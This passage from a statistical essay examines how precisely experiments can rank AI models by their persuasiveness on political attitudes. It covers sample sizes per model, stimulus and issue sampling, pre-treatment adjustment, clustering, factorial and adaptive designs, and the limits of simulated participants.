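| Qwen1.5-32B | 1,149 | 7.35 pp | 0.55 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1,104 | 6.26 pp | 0.58 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1,138 | 5.44 pp | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,107 | 5.24 pp | 0.53 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 1,138 | 4.89 pp | 0.51 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 756 | 3.07 pp | 0.62 |
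| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 692 | 1.68 pp | 0.59 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 663 | 1.24 pp | 0.64 |

The models at the top are clearly more persuasive than those at the bottom. Taking the standard deviation as 17.5 points, about 55 of the 78 possible pairs differ significantly, before any correction for the number of tests. (This and the other comparisons within study 1 are rough calculations, not results from the paper.)

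None of the ten pairs among the top five models differs by a statistically significant amount. The widest gap, between Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen1.5-110B-chat, is 0.97 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.58, which gives a p-value of 0.09. A study would need about 5,100 people per model to detect a true gap of that size with 80% power. Five models would need more than 25,000 people, while study 1 had 22,149 persuasive first conversations for all 13 models.

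The estimated persuasive effects of Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o differ by only 0.27 pp. Both models had large groups, so the 95% interval for the gap is fairly narrow, from about −0.4 to 0.9 pp. Detecting a true gap of 0.27 pp would take about 66,000 people per model.

Unequal sample sizes can also make similar models look different. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen1.5-72B-chat have almost the same estimated effect, but only Llama is significantly ahead of Qwen1.5-32B (p = 0.02, compared with p = 0.07 for Qwen1.5-72B-chat), because four times as many people talked to Llama. A reader who counted each model's significant wins would rank Llama higher partly because of its sample size.

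### The comparison of four advanced models

Study 3 could detect smaller differences between models than study 1 because, although it had fewer participants, it split them among fewer models. About 2,600 people talked to each of the three OpenAI models in their standard form, and 974 talked to Grok-3. The paper reports the comparisons with the newer GPT-4o. The other three rows are calculated from those comparisons, using a standard deviation of 16.

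| Pair (more persuasive model first) | Difference | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) and GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3.15 pp | 0.43 | under 0.001 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) and Grok-3 | 2.72 pp | 0.59 | under 0.001 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.89 pp | 0.44 | under 0.001 |
| GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 | 1.46 pp | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) and GPT-4.5 | 1.26 pp | 0.44 | 0.004 |
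| Grok-3 and GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.43 pp | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Five of the six differences are significant without correction for multiple comparisons. It is unclear whether Grok-3 or the older GPT-4o is more persuasive, because the interval for their difference runs from about −0.7 to 1.6 percentage points.

The paper's best-known comparison, the 3.50 pp gap between the two versions of GPT-4o, uses twice as many people because it combines conversations with the standard models and conversations in which a reward model chose the replies. With 5,348 people for the newer version and 5,271 for the older one, the standard error falls to 0.30 pp. The gap is nearly 12 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. It is larger than the 3.15 pp in the table because the two versions differed more when a reward model chose the replies.

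Dropout doesn't explain the gap either. Study 3 lost 3.2% of its participants after they were assigned to a group and before they gave a final answer. When Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming these people had not changed their minds, the gap shrank only to 3.36 pp.

### Do the estimates repeat?

Four models appeared in more than one study, which makes it possible to check how stable the numbers are. Standard errors are in brackets.

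| Model | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.43 (0.26) | 8.45 (0.63) | 8.62 (0.41) |
| GPT-4.5 | – | 11.42 (0.69) | 10.50 (0.43) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 (0.53) | 5.92 (0.44) | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.70 (0.31) | 7.64 (0.36) | – |

The three estimates for GPT-4o are closer together than expected from their standard errors. Even if the true effect were identical each time, three estimates would agree this well only about 8% of the time. So the method gives consistent results, but some repetitions will probably differ from the last by more than 0.2 pp.

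GPT-4.5 is more typical. Its estimates from studies 2 and 3 differ by 0.92 pp, and the standard error of that difference is 0.81 pp, so chance alone could easily produce it. But 0.92 pp is most of the 1.26 pp by which the newer GPT-4o leads GPT-4.5 within study 3, where both models faced the same pool of participants. Someone who instead compared GPT-4.5's result from study 2 (11.42 pp) with GPT-4o's from study 3 (11.80 pp) would conclude that the two models were about equally persuasive.

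The estimates for Llama 3.1 405B differ most, by 1.06 pp (p = 0.03). The paper's main table lists 8.10 for study 2, but that includes 2,801 extra conversations in which the model always had to argue using information, which it could make up in most of them. Without those conversations, the estimate is 7.64. The drop may be due to the change from ten issues to 697, or to chance, since one p-value of 0.03 among several comparisons is not unusual.

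### Why a large total can mislead

The paper's total of 76,977 participants is the sum across its three studies and includes some people more than once. Only 42,357 different people took part, in an average of 1.8 studies each if nobody entered the same study twice. *How do AI models persuade?*, the public summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also gives the total as "over 76,000 participants".

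The results describe about 42,000 members of one online panel, many of whom had already debated politics with a chatbot in an earlier study. This matters little for comparing models within a study, because participants are randomly assigned to models, but it matters more for claims about people in general. Estimates from two studies are also not completely independent when some of the same people took part in both.

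The total is too low in one respect, because it leaves out 28,549 responses from the second conversation in study 1. Of these, 25,650 came from persuasive conversations with a single model, GPT-4o, and the rest came from a control group. They helped the researchers compare prompts and train the reward model, but they don't show whether GPT-4o is more persuasive than other models.

Across the three studies, people had about 91,800 persuasive conversations with a model. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o accounts for 42% of them and Llama 3.1 405B for another 22%. The other models account for the remaining 36%.

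The number of people per model is therefore a much better guide to precision than the total:

| Experiment | Total | People per model | Smallest detectable difference between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 25,982 | 350 to 2,400 | 4.7 to 1.8 pp |
| Conversations, study 1 | 29,560 | 663 to 6,686 | 2.7 to 1.0 pp |
| Conversations, study 2 (GPT models) | 27,605 | 668 to 691 | 2.4 pp |
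| Conversations, study 3 | 19,812 | 974 to 2,686 | 1.7 to 1.2 pp |

The last column gives a range, from a comparison of the two smallest groups to a comparison of the two largest. For study 3, the range starts instead with a comparison of Grok-3 and one of the larger groups. All figures are for 80% power.

Study 2 had nearly 8,000 more participants than study 3, but its comparison of GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o was only half as precise because most of its participants talked to a Llama model. About 2,000 of the 27,605 participants (7%) talked to a GPT model in its standard form.

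Comparing models within a subset of participants leaves even fewer people per model. Study 3 divided participants among eight prompts, so each model had about 330 people per prompt, enough to reliably detect only gaps of 3.5 percentage points or more.

### Tests of newer models

None of the models in these two projects is current. GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Grok-3 were among the most advanced in May 2025, but their developers have since released several generations of successors. So the rankings are mainly of historical interest, though an equally large experiment on today's models would have about the same precision.

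Experiments published in 2026 cover newer models with smaller groups. The second of two studies by Chen and colleagues, from November 2025, compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4. It had 6,157 participants. The researchers analysed 4,790 chatbot conversations, about 1,200 per model, half on the minimum wage and half on immigration.

The results are shares of people who changed sides, so they can't be compared with the attitude points above. On the minimum wage, Claude moved 16.7% of people, GPT-5 14.5%, Gemini 13.6% and Grok 10.7%, each with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. A rough calculation from the published figures, allowing for the shared placebo group, puts Claude's lead over Grok at about four standard errors and its lead over GPT-5 at about one and a half. The results distinguish the first model from the last, but the order in between is uncertain.

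Chen and colleagues describe the ranking as stable, and the four models did finish in the same order on both issues, which would happen only one time in 24 if the order were random. But the ranking averages over two prompts, which hides how much the order differed between them. When the prompt simply asked the model to persuade, GPT-5 came first, at 20.4%. When the prompt told the model to use information, GPT-5 came last, at 11.0%, and Claude led with 20.3%. Only about 600 people per model saw each prompt, so the exact positions are unreliable. However, GPT-4.1 also did much worse with the information prompt in the larger first study (12.7% against 17.1%), so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

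Hackenburg and colleagues tested six models in their 2026 comparison with human persuaders, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. In the three studies on political attitudes, 4,055 people had 16,088 conversations, or about four each.

The experiment had plenty of power for its main question. AI beat elite debaters, all semifinalists or better at major international competitions, by 4.6 pp (interval 3.1 to 6.1). The researchers could pool all the AI models for that comparison, but comparing the models with each other is harder. In the third study, the AI and control groups together had 1,469 conversations (by subtraction from the published totals), so its three models averaged fewer than 490 each. If the standard deviation is 16 and each conversation is with a different person, the smallest detectable gap between two models is about 3 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues report that Claude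 Opus 4.6 consistently performed best, but groups of that size are too small to confirm a lead of 1 or 2 pp.

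## Why more participants cannot replace more messages and issues

The calculations so far account only for chance differences in which people end up in which arm. But a model's output varies too. The 24-model experiment used 30 messages from each model, and another 30 would have given a somewhat different score. The choice of ten issues also affects the result. Recruiting more readers measures the effect of those 30 messages more precisely, but it does not show whether the model's next 30 would be as persuasive.

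### Clark's argument about words

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973, in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In a typical language experiment, people respond to two kinds of words, such as nouns and verbs. Researchers checked whether the result would hold for other people, but not whether it would hold for other nouns and verbs. Clark argued that words vary individually, just as people do, and that the analysis has to allow for both kinds of variation (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013, *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*). Statisticians call a factor fixed if the tested items are the only ones of interest, and random if they stand in for a larger population.

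Barr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cat food example. A manufacturer tests two recipes over 28 days, with two meals a day. The cats eat 107 grams per meal of one recipe and 93 grams of the other, and a simple test on the 56 meals gives p = 0.09. But only seven cats took part. Serving them more meals would show more precisely what these seven cats like, but not what other cats like. In a persuasion experiment, the messages correspond to the cats and the readers to the meals.

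Clark's paper led language researchers to expect a result to be significant both across people and across words. The argument had less influence in other fields. According to *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), psychologists still seldom accounted for the sampling of stimuli in their analyses, despite many warnings.

*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) shows that when all participants respond to the same sample of stimuli, power usually levels off below 100% as the number of participants grows. The maximum depends on the stimuli and can be low. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives an example with an effect of half a standard deviation, where differences between stimuli make up 30% of the total variance. Power in that example cannot exceed about 20% with eight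 stimuli, or about 70% with 32 (both calculated from the paper's formula). The paper also cites a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

### Three sources of error

Suppose two models write *m* messages each, spread evenly over the same *k* issues, and *n* people per model read one message each. The variance of the difference between the models, which is its standard error squared, is

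2σ²/*n* + 2τ²/*m* + 2ω²/*k*

| Term | What varies | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ²/*n* | People end up with different attitudes after the same message | More people |
| 2τ²/*m* | A model writes better and worse messages on the same issue | More messages |
| 2ω²/*k* | A model does relatively better on some issues than on others | More issues |

Here σ is the residual standard deviation from the earlier calculations, τ is the standard deviation for messages, and ω is the standard deviation for the match between model and issue. Adding participants shrinks only the participant term, so the standard error cannot fall below the square root of the sum of the other two terms, however many people take part.

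The formula omits differences in how easy it is to persuade people on each issue. If both models argue about the same issues, an easy issue raises both scores, so its effect cancels out of the difference, much as chance variation in a shared control group does.

Variation across issues does not cancel out of the estimate of a single model's persuasive effect. In the 24-model experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the effect of a model of average size varied across issues with a standard deviation of 2.32 pp. With ten issues, this variation adds a standard error of 0.73 pp (2.32/√10) to the average effect of 5.77 pp. The published interval for that average implies a total standard error of about 0.87 pp, so most of the uncertainty comes from the issues.

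Variation between issues also doesn't cancel when two models argue about different issues, as often happens in separate experiments. With ten issues per model, the choice of issues alone gives the difference between the models a standard error of 2.32 × √(2/10), or 1.04 pp.

### What 30 messages per model can show

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much the messages differ in their true effects, after separating out chance variation among readers. The standard deviation was 3.42 pp. With 30 messages per model, message sampling alone therefore gives the difference between two models a standard error of

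3.42 × √(2/30) = 0.88 pp

Multiplying the standard error by 2.80 gives a minimum detectable effect of about 2.5 pp at 80% power. This figure is calculated from the published variance component and is not a result reported in the paper. Even with an unlimited number of readers, this set of messages could not reliably test for smaller differences. In the study, the estimated standard deviation across models of the same size is only 0.98 pp, which implies an average gap of about 1.1 pp between two such models.

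The table shows the power to detect a true difference of 2 pp, using the rough σ of 22 points from the earlier discussion of this experiment:

| People per model | Power, ignoring message sampling | Power, with 30 messages per model |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 23% | 19% |
| 2,400 | 88% | 45% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 57% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 62% |

Having too few readers added more error than having too few messages for the small models, which had about 350 readers each. The reverse was true for the four largest models, which had about 2,400 readers each. The two sources of error are equal at about 40 readers per message (22²/3.42² is 41), and the largest models had about 81. Counting both sources raises the smallest difference the experiment could detect between two of the largest models from 1.8 to 3.0 pp.

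The comparison with human writers is less precise because it used only ten human messages, one per issue. If human messages vary as much as the models' do, the smallest detectable difference is 3.5 pp from message sampling alone and about 4.1 pp with variation among readers included. The researchers also picked those ten messages for their persuasiveness, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary human writing.

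The figure of 2.5 pp depends on several assumptions:

- **The estimate of 3.42 pp is itself uncertain.** Its published interval runs from 2.86 to 3.98 pp, which puts the smallest detectable difference between 2.1 and 2.9 pp.
- **The calculation assumes that all models are equally variable.** The incoherent texts from some small models probably widened the spread. If the standard deviation for the best models were only 2 pp, 30 messages would be enough to detect a difference of 1.4 pp.
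- **It treats a model's three messages on an issue as independent.** The published analysis had no separate term for a model being unusually good on a particular issue, so the 3.42 probably includes some of that variation. If a quarter of the message variance were of this kind, the smallest detectable difference would rise to about 3.0 pp.

### What ten issues can show

The published results do not give ω directly, but they do show how much the advantage of larger models varied between issues. On average, the persuasive effect rose by 1.26 pp for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of a model's size. This scaling slope had a standard deviation of 0.87 across issues. With ten issues, the contribution to its standard error is

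0.87/√10 = 0.28

The slope's published interval, 0.65 to 1.87, implies a total standard error of about 0.31. Having only ten issues accounts for nearly 80% of the slope's variance, calculated as the squared standard error due to issues divided by the squared total. The paper doesn't report this share, which is also derived from its published figures. Unlimited participants and messages would have cut the standard error only to 0.28. Spreading the original number of participants and messages over 20 issues would have cut it to about 0.24.

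Ten issues are also too few to estimate the variation between issues precisely. The interval for the estimate of 0.87 runs from 0.52 to 1.56. If the other sources of error stay the same, issues still account for more than half of the total, between 56% and 92%.

A more serious assumption is that the ten issues are a random sample. Hackenburg and colleagues hand-picked them from an earlier study, choosing issues on which people could be persuaded and neither party's supporters held extreme views on average. The results may carry over to similar issues, but no formula can extend them to issues on which almost everyone has made up their mind.

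If one model is ten times the size of another, the same figures give an expected gap of 2.9 pp between them, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 pp across issues. Averaging over ten issues leaves a standard error of 0.63 pp, so the smallest detectable difference is 1.8 pp even with unlimited participants and messages.

The choice of issues can also change the size of the gaps between models. Messages about affirmative action had small effects and model size mattered little, while on veterans' healthcare both the effects and the advantage of larger models were bigger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the advantage may be similar on both issues as a proportion of the average effect. If so, a researcher who picks issues where people are easy to persuade will find larger gaps in points between the same models.

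### How consistently one kind of message beats another

Research on human-written messages gives another reason to test many messages. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses covering a total of 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis examined one choice a writer can make, such as whether to tell a story or mention opposing arguments.

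The average differences were small, with a median correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. But the results varied widely from study to study. O'Keefe and Hoeken measured this variation with a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall, whereas a confidence interval covers only the average effect.

Messages with a story, for example, were more persuasive on average, with a correlation of 0.067 and a confidence interval of 0.028 to 0.105. The prediction interval ran from −0.107 to 0.237, so in some studies the version without a story would be more persuasive. For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval included effects in both directions. One of the two exceptions was giving more evidence, which is consistent with the success of the information prompt in the 2025 conversation experiments.

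Specifying the circumstances did not help much. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at 93 cases limited to one condition, such as a particular medium, and 90 of the prediction intervals still included effects in both directions. With two conditions, 211 of 214 did.

Differences between models may be more consistent than this, because the 1,149 studies varied in their audiences and procedures, while an experiment that compares models keeps those the same. A model's advantage may also come from many features of its writing at once. Still, the advantage of larger models in the 24-model experiment shows a similar pattern. A rough 95% prediction interval for the scaling slope on a new issue runs from −0.6 to 3.1 (calculated from the published estimates). Larger models would probably do better on most issues, but perhaps not on all.

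### Conversations, hundreds of issues and random prompts

Live conversations largely solve the problem of too few messages, because the model produces new text for every participant. The number of messages grows with the number of participants, and differences between messages become part of the ordinary variation between participants. The σ of 16 points for the 2025 conversation experiments already includes these differences. If conversations varied as much as the written messages did, they would account for less than 5% of that variance.

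Researchers can get the same benefit with written messages by generating a new one for each reader. With 2,400 different messages per model instead of 30, the 24-model experiment could have detected a difference of 1.8 pp rather than 3.0 pp between two of its largest models, without any extra participants. Judd and colleagues show that giving every participant different stimuli always yields more power than giving everyone the same ones, if the number of responses per person stays the same. They warn that finding enough stimuli may not be feasible, since 30 participants who respond to 15 each would need 450, but a language model can easily write that many messages. However, researchers can't easily check every message beforehand, and with one reader per message they can't tell which ones worked.

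Thousands of conversations about ten issues still cover only ten issues, even though each conversation produces new text. The later conversation experiments used 697 issues. If issues matter as much in conversations as they did for written messages, using 697 instead of ten would reduce the error due to the choice of issues from 0.63 to about 0.08 percentage points when comparing two models that differ tenfold in size. But an experiment with 697 issues and 2,600 people per model can't show which model is best on a particular issue, because each model is tested on only about four people per issue.

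If issues varied as much as they did in the American experiment, the switch to 697 issues could easily have shifted a model's estimate by 0.7 pp, which is most of the drop in Llama 3.1 405B's estimate between the first two conversation studies. But harder issues should have lowered GPT-4o's estimate too, and it barely changed.

Prompts are another source of error. A prompt influences every conversation that uses it, so its quirks do not average out as more people take part. Prompts that suit one model better than another add a fourth term to the formula, and only using more prompts shrinks that term. An experiment with a single prompt has this error too, but its standard errors do not reflect it. The choice of prompt can matter a lot, as when GPT-5 fell from first place to last after Chen and colleagues changed the prompt. Randomly assigning eight prompts, as in the last of the 2025 experiments,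 is better than relying on one or two, but eight is still a small sample of the instructions people might give a model.

### When a fixed set of issues is enough

A developer might object that a benchmark does not need to represent all of politics, because having every new model argue about the same ten issues is enough to show whether models are getting more persuasive on those issues.

The objection is correct for that purpose, because the issues are then a fixed factor and the issue term drops out of the formula. In the 24-model experiment, treating the ten issues as fixed narrows the interval for the scaling slope from 0.65–1.87 to about 1.0–1.5 (a rough calculation from the published figures). The narrower interval is valid for conclusions about these ten issues, but conclusions about similar issues need the wider one.

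However, even if the issues are treated as fixed, the messages are not, because a model will write something different next time. The message term therefore remains unless the only question is how well those particular texts work. With one message per model, a difference might come from a striking fact that appears in only one of the texts. Wells and Windschitl argue in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that failing to sample stimuli can cast doubt on what an experiment measured, as well as on whether the result applies elsewhere. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends that replications use a new set of stimuli, often a larger one. Showing the original 720 messages to new people would test whether those messages work, but not whether new messages from the same models would work as well.

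Researchers also rarely limit their conclusions to the issues they tested. Calling one model more persuasive than another encourages readers to apply the ranking elsewhere. According to *The generalizability crisis*, psychology researchers often draw broader conclusions than their statistics support, and leaving out sources of variation such as stimuli can greatly increase the rate of false positives.

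The right design depends on what the researchers want to claim. A government worried about a single referendum needs to test many messages on that issue. If a developer can recruit 4,000 people per model and wants to know whether a new model is more persuasive in general, it should have 20 people discuss each of 200 issues rather than 400 people discuss each of 10.

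## Gaining precision without recruiting more people

Recruitment is expensive, so researchers also try to increase precision through what they ask each person, how they assign people to models and how they analyse the answers. These methods reduce the sample needed by anywhere from almost nothing to about two thirds.

### Measuring attitudes before the conversation

The standard deviation of 16 points in the earlier calculations already includes the largest of these gains in precision, which comes from adjusting for people's attitudes before the conversation. Someone who starts at 80 will usually finish higher than someone who starts at 20, whichever model they talk to. Including the first answer in a regression removes this predictable variation. If the correlation between the answers before and after the conversation is ρ, the remaining variance is 1 − ρ² times the original.

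Suppose final attitudes have a standard deviation of 27 points and ρ is 0.8. Adjustment leaves 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the original variance, so the standard deviation falls to 27 × √0.36 = 16.2 points. The required sample is proportional to the variance, so the adjusted comparison needs 36% as many people.

Detecting a difference of 2 pp with 80% power would take 2,860 people per arm without a first answer. With one, the number depends on ρ:

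| Correlation (ρ) | People per arm, adjusting for the first answer | People per arm, comparing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,400 | 3,430 |
| 0.6 | 1,830 | 2,290 |
| 0.8 | 1,030 | 1,140 |
| 0.9 | 540 | 570 |

The last column applies when researchers subtract the first answer from the final one and compare the average changes. If both answers have the same standard deviation, this multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between them, so below a correlation of 0.5 it is less precise than ignoring the first answer. Regression avoids this problem. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* that it gives an uninformative first answer a weight near zero, so the result is about as precise as with no adjustment.

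The extra questions take little time, but some people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would shrink every model's effect. The gain in precision is unusually large in persuasion research, where people answer the same questions minutes apart. Arbour and colleagues cite a review of eight large social science experiments in which adjustment cut the variance by a median of about 25%.

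### Several conversations with each person

Researchers can also recruit fewer people by asking each participant to have several conversations, though they still pay for the time. However, four conversations with one person usually provide less information than one conversation with each of four people, because some people are easy to persuade on almost any issue and others hardly change their views.

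The **design effect** is the factor by which this similarity inflates the variance. If each person has *m* conversations and *r* is the correlation between outcomes from the same person, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Suppose 1,000 people each have four conversations with the same model, and *r* is 0.3. The design effect is 1.9, so the 4,000 conversations give as much precision as about 2,100 conversations, each with a different person. An analyst who treats them as independent will get standard errors that are 27% too small.

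Clustered standard errors prevent this mistake. The analyst adds up each person's deviations from the values the regression predicts, then estimates chance variation from those 1,000 totals. If a person's deviations tend to go in the same direction, the totals are large and the standard error grows.

When each person has several conversations, comparisons are more precise if researchers randomly assign a model to each conversation. An easily persuaded person then raises the scores of several models, so much of that effect cancels in the comparison. Clustering standard errors by person is still advisable, because people may also differ in which model persuades them most.

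One response can also affect another. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), each participant saw six charity appeals, three by human writers and three by GPT-4.5, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. In the first of two experiments, 658 people provided nearly 4,000 responses, and the AI appeals raised slightly more money. But the appeals competed for the same ten cents. If an AI appeal draws one cent away from a human appeal, the gap between them widens by two cents, which could not happen if each person saw only one appeal.

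### The comparison with expert humans

In their 2026 comparison of AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, and repeated conversations made up most of the data. In the three studies of political attitudes, people could return for several sessions. Each time, software randomly assigned them to an AI, a human persuader or a neutral chat, without telling them whether their partner was human.

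The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI and ordinary online workers | 8.2 pp | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| AI and tournament performers | 5.6 pp | 4.1 to 7.1 |
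| AI and professional canvassers | 5.9 pp | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| AI and elite debaters | 4.6 pp | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| AI and coached debaters | 4.1 pp | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length, and coached debaters | 0.0 pp | −1.7 to 1.6 |

In a fourth study, each participant had one conversation and could donate part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to AI donated 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than those who talked to the canvassers (11.3 to 18.1).

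The analysis allowed for differences between participants and also between persuaders. It had to account for persuaders because 56 debaters held 1,030 conversations, about 18 each. If a few debaters had been far better than the rest, the conversations would have provided much less information about debaters in general. But the standard deviation between persuaders of the same class was only about 0.7 pp, compared with 16 pp between individual participants, which gives a design effect of about 1.03 (calculated from the published figures).

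Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as the budget, the schedule and the participant pool allowed, rather than calculating a required sample size. They aimed for about 1,000 conversations per class of human persuader, which was ample for detecting a gap of about 5 pp. Detecting a 1 pp gap between two models takes 25 times as many people as detecting a 5 pp gap.

The study also measured a difference as small as those between models. Coaching raised the debaters' persuasive effect by an estimated 1.0 pp, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The study therefore could not show whether coaching had helped, although it clearly established that AI was more persuasive than the debaters.

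### Testing several factors at once

In a factorial experiment, researchers randomise several features of a conversation independently. Suppose 4,000 people each talk to one of two models, with one of two prompts, and with or without personalisation. Researchers can use all 4,000 people to measure the effect of each feature, with 2,000 people on either side of each comparison. Three separate experiments with groups of the same size would need 12,000 people.

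Hackenburg and colleagues used this approach in their 2025 conversation experiments. From the same conversations, they estimated the effect of personalization (0.43 pp) and how much more persuasive the information prompt was than a plain instruction to persuade (2.29 pp, 1.84 to 2.75).

Each result is an average over the other factors, in the proportions the researchers chose. Those proportions matter only if the factors interact. For example, the newer GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4.5 disappeared with the information prompt. The published estimates imply that if half the conversations had used that prompt instead of an eighth, the average lead would have been 0.6 pp, about half as large.

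The reward model added 2.32 pp to the open-source models but only 0.63 pp, on average, to commercial models such as GPT-4o and Grok-3, so an average across all models would describe neither group well. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' candidate replies varied less, which gave the reward model less to choose from.

### How large the control group should be

In an experiment with *k* models and one control group, extra people in the control group improve every estimate of a persuasive effect at once. With *n* people per model and *c* in the control group, the variance of one effect is σ²(1/*n* + 1/*c*). For a fixed total, this is smallest when

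*c* = √*k* × *n*

With four models, the control group should be twice as large as each model's arm. With 16 models, it should be four times as large.

However, this rule is for measuring each model's effect, and it makes rankings less precise. The table shows what four models and 6,000 people can achieve with a standard deviation of 16 and 80% power:

| Control group | People per model | Smallest detectable effect of one model | Smallest detectable difference between two models |
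|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | – | 1.6 pp |
| 600 | 1,350 | 2.2 pp | 1.7 pp |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.8 pp | 1.8 pp |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1.7 pp | 2.0 pp |

Each person assigned to the control group is one fewer available for ranking the models. Typical effects are around 10 percentage points, so a control group of 600 is enough to show that all four models persuade. The four-model study by Chen, Kalla and Le had a placebo group about twice the size of each model's group, which was therefore ideal for measuring the effects but not for ranking the models.

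Unequal arms also make sense when some conversations cost more than others. For a fixed budget, the comparison is most precise when the ratio of AI to human conversations is the square root of the ratio of human to AI costs. If a conversation with a human persuader costs nine times as much as one with an AI, the best split is three AI conversations for every human one. In the first two expert-human studies, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 6,489 conversations with unrestricted AI and about 1,000 with each class of human persuader. Extra AI conversations soon add little precision, though. With 1,000 human conversations, going from 1,000 to 6,000 AI conversations cuts the variance of the comparison by 42%, and an unlimited number would cut it by only 50%.

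### Sending more people to the leading models

An adaptive experiment changes how participants are allocated to arms as results come in. In Thompson sampling, a common version, researchers calculate the probability that each arm is best after each batch, and assign the next participants in proportion to those probabilities. Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green (2021), in *Adaptive Experimental Design*, used simulations and real applications to study when such designs find the best treatment faster. They also developed a version designed to compare the best treatment with a control group precisely.

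A simpler scheme shows the possible gain. With eight models and 8,000 people, a fixed design tests each model on 1,000 people and can detect differences of 2.0 pp. Suppose researchers instead test all eight models on 500 people each, the best four on another 500 each, and the best two of those on another 1,000 each. The total is still 8,000, but each finalist is tested on 2,000 people, which would be enough to detect a difference of 1.4 pp if the finalists had been fixed in advance.

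This scheme can drop the best model early. With 500 people per model, a model that is truly 1 pp better than another will trail it after the first stage about 16% of the time. Estimates for the dropped models also stay imprecise, so the scheme is better for finding the most persuasive model than for ranking all the models or estimating a trend.

Simple averages from an adaptive experiment are also biased. If two identical models each have a true effect of 10 pp, then after 100 people per model, chance alone will put the leader at 10.9 pp and the other at 9.1 pp on average (ignoring error in the control group). If the next 800 people all talk to the leader, its estimate falls to about 10.1 pp. The other model gets no new data and stays at 9.1 pp, so two equally persuasive models appear to be about 1 pp apart.

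Analysts can correct this by weighting each response by the inverse of the probability that the person would get that model at that point. A response from a model with a 10% chance of selection then counts five times as much as one from a model with a 50% chance. This works only if every model always keeps some chance of selection, so it would not work in the example above, where the trailing model's chance fell to zero. Very large weights also make the estimates less precise.

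### Simulated participants

Language models can also simulate participants or judge how persuasive a message is. This costs very little, but adding simulated participants reduces only random error. If the simulation favours one model's style by 3 percentage points, that bias will remain even with a million simulated participants.

Simulated people do not change their minds as real people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their view. Eight language models judged replies from 3,016 pairs, each containing one reply that changed the poster's view and one reply to the same post that did not. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. People responded better to replies that brought in something new, while the models favored replies that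 stayed close to the original post. The models' judgments matched one another more than they matched people's, so combining several models would probably not remove the error. Simulated participants can also exaggerate persuasion. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025), they reported larger increases in pro-environmental intentions than real people did.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports a more favourable result, in which a judge model's scores separated replies that had changed someone's view from replies that had not. But that is easier than ranking two models whose average effects differ by one to three points.

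Automated rankings also disagree with each other. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published automated tests on the same 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Fable came first on two and last on another. The average rank correlation between the eight reliable tests was 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Part of the disagreement arose because some models refused some tasks, especially manipulative ones. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found that even within one test, the ranking of leading models depended on which simulated listener was used.

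Training the simulator on real data from the same experiment helps less than it seems to. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, simulated two field trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination. In the Swedish trial, a cash payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among participants held out for testing. Four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Training on a fifth of the trial's own participants made the predicted vaccination rates realistic, but the predicted treatment effects mostly repeated the chance errors in that fifth. Those predicted effects were no more reliable than a forecast of no effect for any treatment.

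### Correcting predictions with real answers

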